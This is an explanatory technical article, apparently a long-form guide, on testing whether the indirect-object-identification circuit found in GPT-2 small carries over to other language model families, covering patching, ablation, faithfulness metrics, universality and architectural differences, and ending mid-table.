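# Testing a circuit found in one language model in another model family

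## What a circuit is and what it means to test one in another model

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Much of the work on language models is about circuits. A circuit is a small subgraph of a model's parts that accounts for the model's behaviour on one task. Researchers find a circuit in one model, called the source model, but another model may do the same task differently. Porting a circuit means turning the claim about the source model into a test and running it on a second model, called the target model.

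A model family is a set of models from one developer that share an architecture, a tokenizer and most of a training recipe. Examples are GPT-2 (OpenAI), Pythia (EleutherAI), Llama (Meta), Gemma (Google) and Qwen (Alibaba). GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium differ mainly in size, while Llama models also differ from GPT-2 in how they split text into tokens, how their layers work and the data they were trained on.

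### The parts of a transformer

All of these models are transformers. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has separate tokens for "Mary" with and without a space before it. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, which starts the residual stream at that token's position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

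Each layer holds several attention heads and one MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector from the same position and every earlier one. Positions whose keys match the query better receive a larger share of attention, and the shares add up to one. The head then adds up the value vectors from these positions, weighted by their shares, and writes the result into the stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that one pair of matrices (query and key) determines which positions a head attends to and another pair (value and output) determines what it writes, so researchers can study the two separately. An MLP block transforms the information at each position without moving any of it between positions.

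A transformer can be drawn as a graph because each head and MLP block reads from a running sum and adds its output to it. The heads and MLP blocks are the nodes, and an edge runs from one node to another if the second node's input includes the first node's output. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. Researchers label a head by its layer and its number within the layer, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

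### The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small

The best-known circuit, described in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), performs indirect object identification (IOI). This is the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three steps are enough: find the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues traced this procedure to 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes.

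| Class | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | At the word after the first "John", record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first one, using the previous token heads' record, and signal the same repetition |
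| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final word, attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final word, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names as the name movers do, but lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly minor until the name movers are disabled, then take over the copying |

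Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, using path patching (which changes only what one part sends to another along a chosen connection) to find the heads that mattered at each stage. They then checked what each class of head did. On average, the name movers put 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. When the researchers simulated perfect attention to a name, that name was among the head's top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The S-inhibition heads sent two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about which position to avoid, and the position signal had more than twice the effect.

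The circuit consists of 26 attention heads and no MLP blocks. Wang and colleagues left the MLP blocks running when they studied the heads, but when they disabled every MLP block after the first, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one. The circuit therefore describes how information about names moves through the model but doesn't explain what the MLPs contribute.

### Logit difference, patching and ablation

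The usual measure of performance on IOI is the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. In the *Exploratory Analysis Demo* from TransformerLens, an interpretability software library, GPT-2 small gives "Mary" a logit of 18.09 and "John" 15.35 on a close variant of the prompt. The difference of 2.74 makes "Mary" about 15 times as probable as "John". The runner-up on that prompt was "the", at 15.38, but the logit difference compares only the two names, so it leaves out the separate choice between a name and an article. Over 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit on 99.3% of them.

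To find out which parts produce that difference, researchers intervene on them. Activation patching replaces a part's output on one prompt with its output on another. The second prompt is normally a counterfactual, which matches the first except for the detail that decides the answer. In this example, it could end "Mary gave a drink to", which makes "John" correct.

In an invented model, head A outputs a single number, also written A, and everything else in the model contributes a number r. The logit difference, always "Mary" minus "John", is (A − 6) + r. On the original prompt, A is 8 and r is 1, so the logit difference is 3. On the counterfactual prompt, A is 4 and r is −1, so the logit difference is −3.

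Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out the procedure as three runs. The first run, on the original prompt, stores A's output. The second, on the counterfactual prompt, gives the baseline of −3. The third repeats the counterfactual prompt but overwrites A's output with the stored 8, which gives (8 − 6) − 1 = 1. The normalised score is the change that the patch caused, divided by the whole gap between the two prompts:

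(patched − counterfactual) / (original − counterfactual) = (1 − (−3)) / (3 − (−3)) = 0.67

A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and a score of 1 means it completely restored the original behaviour. Patching head A restores two thirds of that behaviour.

Patching also works in the other direction, inserting counterfactual activity into the original run, and the two directions can give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain why in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. If either of two heads can do a job alone, restoring one brings the behaviour back, while breaking one changes nothing because the other still works. If the job needs both heads, breaking either one disrupts the behaviour, and restoring only one does not bring it back. GPT-2 small has an example of the first case. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three of its name movers, the logit difference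 fell by only 5% because the backup heads took over.

Ablation means removing a part's contribution. The three common ways to do it give quite different results for head A on the original prompt.

| Ablation of head A | Value that replaces 8 | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 3 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −5 |
| Mean ablation | 6 | 1 |
| Counterfactual ablation | 4 | −1 |

Zero ablation gives the strangest result, even lower than the −3 from the full counterfactual prompt. The later parts of this model are tuned to an output of around 6 and don't normally receive zero. Wang and colleagues suspected a similar problem in GPT-2 small, where zero ablation gave noisy results, and they used mean ablation instead.

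Averaging activations over a set of prompts removes whatever varies across them and keeps whatever stays constant, so the choice of prompts matters. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over ordinary IOI sentences would have preserved the fact that one name occurs twice. Counterfactual ablation goes further by replacing the evidence for "Mary" with evidence for "John". Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend counterfactual prompts, partly because the inserted values are ones the model really produces. But such a test detects only the parts of the model that respond to the difference between the two prompts.

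### Faithfulness

Patching scores one part at a time. To score a whole circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour survives. The common formula comes from Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(M) − m(empty))

Here m is the performance measure, in this case the logit difference, averaged over a set of prompts. m(M) is its value for the intact model, m(C) its value when only the circuit C is left working, and m(empty) its value when every part is ablated. Suppose the intact model scores 3.5, the circuit alone 2.7 and the fully ablated model −0.5. Faithfulness is then (2.7 + 0.5) / (3.5 + 0.5) = 0.8, so the circuit accounts for 80% of the difference in performance between the intact and fully ablated models.

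Wang and colleagues used a simpler comparison. They divided their circuit's logit difference, 3.10, by the full model's, 3.56, and got 87%. The formula gives the same result if m(empty) is zero. If an ablation instead pushed the empty model to −3.56, a circuit with the same logit difference of 3.10 would score 94%. Faithfulness scores from the source and target models are therefore comparable only if both use the same kind of ablation.

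Scores above 1 are possible too. When Wang and colleagues removed the two negative name movers from their circuit, its logit difference rose to 4.07, higher than the whole model's. A circuit that outperforms GPT-2 small in this way is a less accurate description of it. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, therefore reports two measures, one of performance and one of closeness to the full model.

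A faithful circuit can still be incomplete. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and the worst set produced a gap of 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference. The circuit was also about as faithful without its backup and negative heads as with them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) therefore adds a second check, ablating the circuit while the rest of the model runs. If the circuit is complete, performance should drop to the level of the empty model. The source circuit in a port is thus itself an approximation, and a mismatch in the target model may come from something the original account left out.

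### Why researchers port circuits

Many of the best-described circuits were found in small, old models. GPT-2 small dates from 2019 and has 117 million parameters. In tests by Mueller and colleagues, it solved 92% of IOI prompts, but only 6% of simple multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object and none of the addition problems. Llama-3.1 8B solved 92% of the colour questions and 96% of the addition problems. Mueller and colleagues caution that GPT-2 small may rely on qualitatively different mechanisms from larger models. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) also point out in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* that most circuit research examines models at the end of pre-training, while the models in use have usually had further training.

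Finding a circuit from scratch in each new model takes a lot of work. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* that most direct circuit discovery has been done in models of about 8 billion parameters or fewer. Counting heads and MLP blocks, GPT-2 small has 156 nodes and the largest Llama-3 model in their study has 1,056, and the number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. Software can now find the important connections quickly, using gradient-based estimates such as edge attribution patching. Working out what the parts do still largely takes human analysis, according to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026). A researcher testing a known circuit in a new model already has that explanation, and so knows which kinds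 of head to look for and what effect disabling them should have.

Trott (2025) argues in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that the field has not settled what a circuit found in GPT-2 lets us conclude about other models. Head numbers do not carry over, because a head's place within its layer is arbitrary. Even two models with the same architecture and training data may use differently numbered heads for the same job. A part's role, meaning what it does in the algorithm regardless of its layer or head number, can carry over.

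A component's role can also differ between models in the same family. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found all the main components of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 medium. But the negative name mover in that model, head 19.1, attended only to the second mention of the subject and lowered that name's logit. It contributed more to the right answer than any other head, whereas the negative heads in GPT-2 small worked against the right answer.

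## Stating the claim so that another model can confirm or refute it

Head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small is a name mover. It attends to "Mary" and raises that token's logit. This claim is precise for GPT-2 small, but nobody can test it in another model as it stands, because head numbers don't correspond between models.

### Why head numbers don't carry over

The heads in a layer run in parallel and the layer adds up their outputs, so their order doesn't affect the sum. Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) prove in *LEMON* that if you shuffle a layer's heads and the matching blocks of its output matrix in the same way, the layer computes exactly the same function. With 12 heads, each layer of GPT-2 small has 12! (about 479 million) equivalent numberings. Layer numbers mean more because layers run in sequence, but layer 9 is three quarters of the way through GPT-2 small and less than a third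 of the way through a model with 32 layers.

LEMON is a monitoring system that detects hallucinations and jailbreaks from a model's attention patterns. Its developers tested whether heads with the same layer and head number behave alike in different models by comparing Llama-2-7B with Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. Both models had described the same restaurant from a data record and wrongly written that it was open from Monday to Sunday. At the word "Sunday", the researchers measured how much each head attended to the prompt relative to the text written so far. The two models' values were uncorrelated across the 1,024 pairs of matching heads (r = 0.04). For example, the value for layer 30, head 13 was near the maximum in Llama and near zero in Mistral. When the researchers repeated the comparison on 104 hallucinated words that the two models shared, the correlation averaged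 0.07 and never exceeded 0.19.

Some of the mismatch may come from the text, because the two models had written different sentences around those words. But if heads with the same numbers generally had the same function in both models, at least some of the 104 correlations should have been high.

### Five ways in which two circuits can correspond

Testing a claim in another model requires some other basis for calling two circuits the same. Trott takes his approach from neuroscience, where no two brains are identical, so researchers match cells by properties such as function and connections. He proposes five axes of correspondence.

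| Axis | What the two circuits have in common | Example for name movers |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The job they do | Both models have heads that copy the remaining name |
| Developmental | When they appear in training | The heads appear after a similar number of training tokens |
| Positional | Their layer, or their relative depth | The heads are about three quarters of the way through |
| Relational | Their links to other parts | The heads depend on S-inhibition heads |
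| Configurational | Their geometry | The heads' weights lie in a similar region of the space of possible weights |

Trott considers only the functional axis strictly necessary, though agreement on the others adds confidence. Induction heads do well by this standard because they do the same job in many models, appear at similar points in training and at similar relative depths, and always work with previous token heads. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott adds that, as far as he knows, nobody has checked induction heads on the configurational axis.

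He tested two of the axes on previous token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one. He used 36 Pythia models, with nine random seeds (training runs from different starting weights) at each of four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At 16 points in training, he gave each model English stories and recorded the average share of each head's attention that went to the previous token.

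Strong previous-token attention appeared at about the same point in training in all four model sizes, around 1,000 steps or about 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation in the models' highest scores. In larger models, this attention appeared slightly earlier, rose faster and peaked higher. The heads' positions were less consistent. In the smallest model, which has six layers, the heads formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others, and their positions varied even more between model sizes.

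Trott measured only where the heads attended and didn't disable any of them, so the experiment doesn't establish what they contribute to the models' predictions. All 36 models came from one family and were trained on the same data. Few researchers testing a circuit in another family could repeat the timing test, because most developers don't release checkpoints from the middle of training. In practice, researchers looking for a GPT-2 circuit in a family such as Llama have to rely mainly on what its components do and how they connect, with depth as a rough guide.

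### Strong and weak universality

Researchers also disagree about how detailed a match to expect. The universality hypothesis holds that different models learn similar features and circuits when they train on similar tasks. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) distinguish strong universality, in which the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways, from weak universality, in which models share underlying principles but each implements them somewhat arbitrarily.

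They tested both versions on small networks that learned group operations, mathematical tasks such as addition on a clock face. On a clock with 113 hours, a network can turn each number into a rotation, combine two rotations and read the sum from the final angle. Adding 1 could mean 1/113 of a full turn, or 2/113, or 3/113, and a network can use several of these speeds at once. Weak universality predicts only that every network uses rotations. Strong universality predicts that they all use the same speeds as well.

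The results favoured the weak version. Chughtai and colleagues studied seven groups and two architectures, with four seeds each. Every network used a form of the same algorithm, with matrices in place of rotations for the more complex groups, but the choice of matrices varied. On one task, combining reorderings of five objects, 50 networks that differed only in their seed learned different sets and numbers of matrices.

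Later work suggests that some apparent differences depend on the level of detail at which networks are compared. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that solutions that look different at the level of neurons all carry out the same abstract algorithm. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) makes a similar argument about networks in which Zhong and colleagues had reported entirely separate circuits.

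A circuit hypothesis has to specify the level at which the two models should match. For IOI, the natural level is the components' roles and connections, and matching at that level requires only weak universality. Two models could both have name movers and still encode "Mary" in unrelated directions. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that if only weak universality holds, detailed findings may depend on the model family and the task.

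### How far the original explanation reaches

A claim should also go no further than the evidence from the source model. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), an early study of a large model, shows why. It applied methods developed on models like GPT-2 small to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and 64 heads per layer. The task was to give the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Chinchilla was right 68% of the time, while a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family was right 26% of the time, which is about chance.

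The methods worked at this scale. Lieberum and colleagues found that 32 heads and 13 MLP blocks accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect on the correct letter's logit, and patching all 45 together recovered most of the model's performance. Some of the heads were "correct letter" heads, which attend from the final position to the label of the correct answer and raise its logit, much as name mover heads do with names.

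The explanation of what those heads detect held only in part. The researchers compressed the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without hurting performance on ordinary questions, and guessed that these dimensions encode "the Nth item in a list". Changing the punctuation between the answers made no significant difference, which fits this guess. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss (the measure of prediction error). With the labels 1 to 4, the heads seemed to contribute nothing, and Chinchilla did the task badly.

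Lieberum and colleagues left open whether other models use the same algorithm. A researcher testing this should claim only that some heads pick the right label from A, B, C and D. The broader "Nth item" claim already fails in Chinchilla, so the researcher would learn little about a second model by finding that the claim fails there too.

### The IOI circuit as a set of predictions

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on 15 sentence templates filled with single-token English first names. Within that scope, their findings give the following predictions for an untested model on the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In these predictions, "removal" means mean ablation over sentences with no repeated name, and "depth" means GPT-2 small's layer number divided by 12.

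| Role | Attention signature | Effect of removal | Connection | Rough depth | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the remaining name (name movers) | Final word to "Mary" | Logit difference falls, or other heads take over the copying | Write directly to the logits | 75–83% | The heads with the largest direct effect don't attend to "Mary", or don't copy the names they attend to |
| Steer the name movers away from the repeated name (S-inhibition heads) | Final word to second "John" | Name movers attend more to the first "John", and logit difference falls | Feed the name movers' queries | 58–67% | Name movers prefer "Mary" just as strongly after removal |
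| Detect the repetition (duplicate token and induction heads) | Second "John" to the first, or to the word after the first | S-inhibition heads lose their signal, and logit difference falls | Feed the S-inhibition heads' values | 0–50% | Removing all of these heads leaves the S-inhibition signal intact |
| Record the preceding word (previous token heads) | Each word to the one before it | Induction heads no longer find the word after the first "John" | Feed the induction heads' keys | 17–33% | Induction heads attend to the same word after removal |

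The prediction for removing name movers needs its second half because GPT-2 small itself would fail a test that only required the logit difference to fall sharply. Backup heads limited the drop to 5%. A better test is whether the name movers directly affect the logits when they are intact. The table has no rows for negative or backup name movers because a target model could carry out the three-step procedure without them.

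Attention and effect need separate columns because a head can match the claim on one and not the other. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues found a small set of heads with direct effects on the logits, but not all of those heads attended to the two names. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick later found the circuit's main components in that model, so an incomplete match in a preliminary test doesn't establish that the circuit is absent.

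Some predictions can be much more specific. When Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with ones that pointed to the wrong name and the wrong position, the average logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model favoured "John" about as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". Changing the position information in the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads caused at least 88% of the drop that came from patching the S-inhibition heads, while changing the names but keeping the positions caused less than 8%. If a target model showed the reverse pattern, it would be detecting repetition by a different method, even if its heads attended to the same words.

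Depth is the weakest prediction. It can be converted by scaling in proportion, so that layer 9 of 12 becomes layer 24 of 32, which is how Bar-Shalom and colleagues pair layers in models of different depths. But similar functions can appear at different depths. According to *What, Where, and How* (2026), the layers that represent the structure of computer code come early in a DeepSeek model and late in a Qwen model. *Beyond Patching* (2026) places the components that many tasks share early in GPT-2 small but in the middle to late layers of Pythia-160M, although the measurements on Pythia were noisier. A name mover at 50% depth is therefore no reason to reject the hypothesis. The order of the roles is a firmer test, because a head can only influence later layers, so an S-inhibition head that comes after every name mover can't be steering them.

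Researchers can also test the algorithm without looking inside the model. If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues added a sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and the gift, so that both names occurred twice. GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the ordinary sentences. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length wasn't the cause. If a target model rarely made errors when "Mary" was repeated, it would have to be using something beyond this procedure, at least on those passages.

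Before examining the target model, researchers should write down all of these predictions and how large each effect must be to count as a success.

### Choosing the test models

The conclusions a port can support depend on how the target model differs from the source. The smallest change is another seed, which keeps the architecture and training data but starts from different random weights. If a role appears in only some seeds, even the same architecture and training data don't reliably produce it. Seeds can also help explain a missing role in the target family. If one copy of Pythia-160M has no S-inhibition heads, the other eight seeds can show whether the whole family lacks them or that training run was unusual.

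Testing a model of a different size from the same family can show whether the mechanism persists across sizes. In Pythia, Tigges and colleagues found that the IOI algorithm stayed consistent across model sizes and over training, even when individual heads changed function, and that larger models used more components. They conclude that circuits in small models can tell us about larger ones.

That may not extend to other families. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, developed a way to test whether two models share a mechanism without first working out what it is. They made ten variants of each model by altering parts outside its IOI circuit, so the variants should all solve the task in the same way. They checked whether each model's activations were closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. A score of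 0 means the model's own variant was always closer, and a score of 1 means neither was closer overall. Among GPT-2 and Pythia models of 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters, scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

These results suggest that success in a larger GPT-2 does little to predict success in Pythia. But the score compares activations, and two families might encode the same roles differently, so the roles could match despite a low score. There were also exceptions, as Pythia-160M scored higher than expected with GPT-2 medium, and so did Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small.

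The hardest test of a circuit is to look for it in a different model family, because the architecture, tokenizer and training data all change at once. Finding it there is the best evidence that the mechanism is general, although overlapping training data could also explain the result. A failure is harder to interpret because any of the changes could have caused it.

Testing several models helps to separate these causes. For the IOI circuit, GPT-2 medium is a larger model in the same family as GPT-2 small, while Pythia-160M is close to GPT-2 small in size but belongs to a different family. If the predictions hold in GPT-2 medium and fail in several seeds of Pythia-160M, then neither size nor an unlucky seed is a likely explanation. Tests on larger Pythia models can show whether the failure persists with scale, and tests on Llama, Gemma or Qwen models can show whether it is specific to Pythia.

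Models can also be grouped by design rather than developer. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found that circuits for the same tasks differed between architectures in models of about 1 billion parameters. It suggests that regularities may hold within a class of models, such as mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many MLP blocks. A panel would need at least two models from the same class to test that. Even a large panel is a sample of convenience, as Trott points out, because developers release models for their own research or commercial reasons, and the available models don't represent all the models someone could train.

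## Checking the target model's behaviour and its architecture

Testing a circuit in another model only makes sense if that model can do the task. If the model favours the correct name, say "Mary" over "John", on only about half of the prompts, it isn't doing the task that the IOI circuit explains, and a failed search for name movers is no evidence against the circuit hypothesis. So the first step is to score both models' answers on the same kind of prompts before looking inside either one.

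### Measuring the behaviour

Three measures are useful. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the right name has the highest logit of any token in the vocabulary. The preference rate is the share on which the right name has a higher logit than the wrong one, even if other tokens rank above both. The mean logit difference measures the size of that preference. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* reports all three for 500 prompts built like the example about Mary and John.

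| Model | Preference rate | Mean logit difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 99.8% | 4.00 | 90.4% |
| OLMo 1B | 100% | 3.64 | 87.8% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 99.6% | 3.95 | 58.6% |
| "GPT-2 124M" | 57% | not given | 13% |

OLMo and OLMoE come from the Allen Institute for AI, and OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. OLMoE chose between the two names as reliably as the other two 1B models did, but its accuracy was much lower because it ranked a function word or punctuation mark above both names on about 41% of prompts. The indirect object identification (IOI) circuit concerns the choice between names, so the preference rate and logit difference matter most here.

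Small changes in wording can change accuracy a lot. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, found that GPT-2 small answered 79.7% of 300 IOI prompts correctly. It failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which somebody gave "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255. A feature for cryptographic keys was active on almost exactly these 45 prompts, but removing it didn't restore the right answers. A simpler explanation, which they did not test, is that "the keys to" often continues with "the", as in "the keys to the car". Their scoring counts "the" as an error, while the logit difference ignores it. Whatever the cause, results are worth reporting separately for each template and object.

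Each name also needs to be the correct answer equally often. According to the TransformerLens demo, a fixed bias in GPT-2 small's last normalisation step raises the logit of "John" by 1 relative to "Mary", so the demo uses every prompt twice, once with each name as the answer.

There is no agreed cutoff for passing this check, but a weak preference makes later measurements noisier. Patching scores are normalised by the gap in logit difference between the original and counterfactual prompts. If the logit difference goes from 3.5 to −3.5, a stray change of 0.1 shifts the score by about 0.01. If it goes from 0.3 to −0.3, the same change shifts the score by about 0.17, which could be mistaken for a real effect.

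### The 57% result for GPT-2

*Pattern Selectivity* concludes from the 13% accuracy in the last row of the table that GPT-2 small doesn't solve IOI. This contradicts the paper that introduced the circuit. Wang and colleagues found a preference rate of 99.3% in the same model and an average probability of 49% for the right name, which is hard to reconcile with such a low accuracy.

The choice of template can't explain the gap. *Pattern Selectivity* used one template where Wang and colleagues used 15, but it differs from one of those 15 only in starting with "When" instead of "After". Six of the eight prompts in the TransformerLens demo also follow the "When" pattern. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one on all eight, by 1.72 to 5.77.

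A trailing space is another possibility, since *Pattern Selectivity* prints its prompt with a space after the final "to". GPT-2's usual mid-sentence token for "Mary" includes the preceding space. If the prompt already ends in a space, that token would add a second one, and the model has to continue from an unusual input. But the space may only be a typesetting quirk. Pythia 1B reached 90.4% accuracy on what should be the same prompts, so a real trailing space would probably have had to affect only the GPT-2 run.

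The tokenizer could also have lowered GPT-2's score. The names in the paper are single tokens for Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE, but the paper doesn't mention checking this for GPT-2. If GPT-2's tokenizer split a name, the score would compare only the first tokens. Even if the model did no better than chance on every affected prompt, about 86% of the prompts would have to be affected to bring 99.3% down to 57%, which is unlikely with common first names.

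The most likely explanation is that the model was not OpenAI's GPT-2 small. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, a companion paper by the same author, also studies a "GPT-2 124M". That model has the same number of layers and heads as GPT-2 small, but it was trained with nanoGPT, an open-source training program, for 17,600 steps on web text. Early in training, a model can score near or below chance on IOI. *Detection Without Suppression* tracked 15 training runs in two model families and found that IOI accuracy dropped below chance before recovering. During the dip, Pythia-160M's accuracy was 41%, even though its activations already showed that a name had occurred twice.

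OpenAI's GPT-2 small clearly gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on ordinary IOI prompts. The source of the 57% remains uncertain because *Pattern Selectivity* doesn't name the checkpoint. Running OpenAI's weights on the same 500 prompts, with and without the trailing space, would show whether the prompts caused that result. To avoid the same confusion when porting a circuit, researchers should record the exact checkpoint and save at least one prompt as the list of tokens the model received.

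### Architectural differences that change the experiment

A model that passes the behaviour check may still have different parts from GPT-2. The table compares five families.

| | GPT-2 | Pythia | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position information | Added to the stream | Rotary | Rotary | Rotary | Rotary |
| Order within a layer | Attention, then MLP | Both in parallel | Attention, then MLP | Attention, then MLP | Attention, then MLP |
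| Normalisation | LayerNorm | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | RMSNorm, before and after each block | RMSNorm |
| Keys and values | One set per head | One set per head | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Tokenizer adds a start token | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

GPT-2 adds a vector for each position to the residual stream before the first layer. Models with rotary position embeddings instead rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so the match between them depends on the distance between the two words. To recompute attention from stored queries and keys, a researcher has to apply the rotation first. A key patched after the rotation carries its old position, which matters when matching words are at different positions in the two prompts. Analyses that multiply a head's query and key matrices together, without running the model, need a separate product for each distance.

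The position signal in the IOI circuit may still carry over to a model with rotary attention. Wang and colleagues patched in S-inhibition outputs from sentences with longer openings but the same distance between the two mentions of the subject, and the logit difference only changed from 3.56 to 3.57. This suggests that the signal encodes relative position, which rotary attention provides.

In GPT-2, the input to each layer's MLP block includes the output of that layer's attention heads. Pythia runs the heads and the MLP block in parallel on the same input, so a head can't affect the MLP block in its own layer, and the list of possible edges has to leave those connections out. This also changes path patching. When Wang and colleagues measured a head's direct effect on the logits, they let the effect pass through MLP blocks. In Pythia, the first MLP block it can pass through is in the next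 layer.

Every block normalises the residual stream before using it. LayerNorm subtracts the vector's mean and rescales the result, while RMSNorm only rescales. Direct logit attribution therefore has to use the target model's own normalisation, with the scale from the full forward pass. This method estimates how much a head contributes to the logit for "Mary" by passing the head's output through the final normalisation and the matrix that produces logits.

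Gemma 2 also normalises the combined output of a layer's heads before adding it to the residual stream. Removing one head therefore rescales the others' contributions, so attribution has to include this step. The model then compresses its final logits with 30 × tanh(logit/30). Raw logits of 20 and 16 become 17.5 and 14.6, so a difference of 4 shrinks to 2.8. Logit differences from Gemma 2 and GPT-2 are comparable only as shares of each model's baseline, and only roughly.

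OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token through 8 of the 64 MLPs, called experts, in each layer. Patching an early head can change which experts the router chooses in a later layer, so that layer's MLP block computes a different function. Researchers should log the chosen experts with and without the patch, then repeat the patch with the original choice held fixed. The difference between the two patching results is the part of the effect that comes from rerouting. Mean ablation of an MLP block has a related problem, because it averages the outputs of different experts.

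**Start tokens.** Many heads put most of their attention on the first token, whatever it is. By *Pattern Selectivity*'s threshold, this is the dominant pattern for 54% of heads in Pythia 1B, 68% in OLMoE and 78% in OLMo 1B. If the prompt has a start token, that token gets this attention; otherwise the first word does, which in "Mary and John went to the store" is one of the names. All runs on a model should therefore treat the start token the same way. A head in OLMo could be a name mover even if it gives "Mary" much less attention than the 0.59 average for GPT-2 small's name movers, so a fairer attention score leaves out the first position and compares "Mary" with the other words.

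### Shared keys and values, and whether they concentrate circuits

Grouped-query attention changes what counts as a head. Each head in GPT-2 has its own queries, keys and values, whereas several query heads in a grouped-query model share one set of keys and values, which saves memory. With h query heads and n key-value heads, each group has r = h/n query heads. If heads are numbered from 0, query head i uses key-value head ⌊i/r⌋ (i/r rounded down). Qwen2.5-7B has 28 query heads and 4 key-value heads in each layer, so r is 7 and query heads 7 to 13 use key-value head 1.

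Each query head has its own attention pattern and output, so ablating one head's output works as before. Patching a shared key or value affects all seven query heads in the group. For IOI, the connection from S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries can still be tested head by head, but the connection from previous token heads to the induction heads' keys can only be tested for a whole group, unless the software first gives each query head its own copy of the shared keys.

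In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) argues that this sharing also concentrates circuits in fewer heads. He compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models on IOI, induction (continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens) and factual recall. He ranked the heads by their attention for induction, and by the damage from ablating each one for the other two tasks. He then ablated them in that order until the model had lost 80% of its performance.

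| Model | IOI logit difference | Ablations needed: IOI | Induction | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.29 | 5 | over 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.41 | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.55 | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.39 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.37 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.79 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

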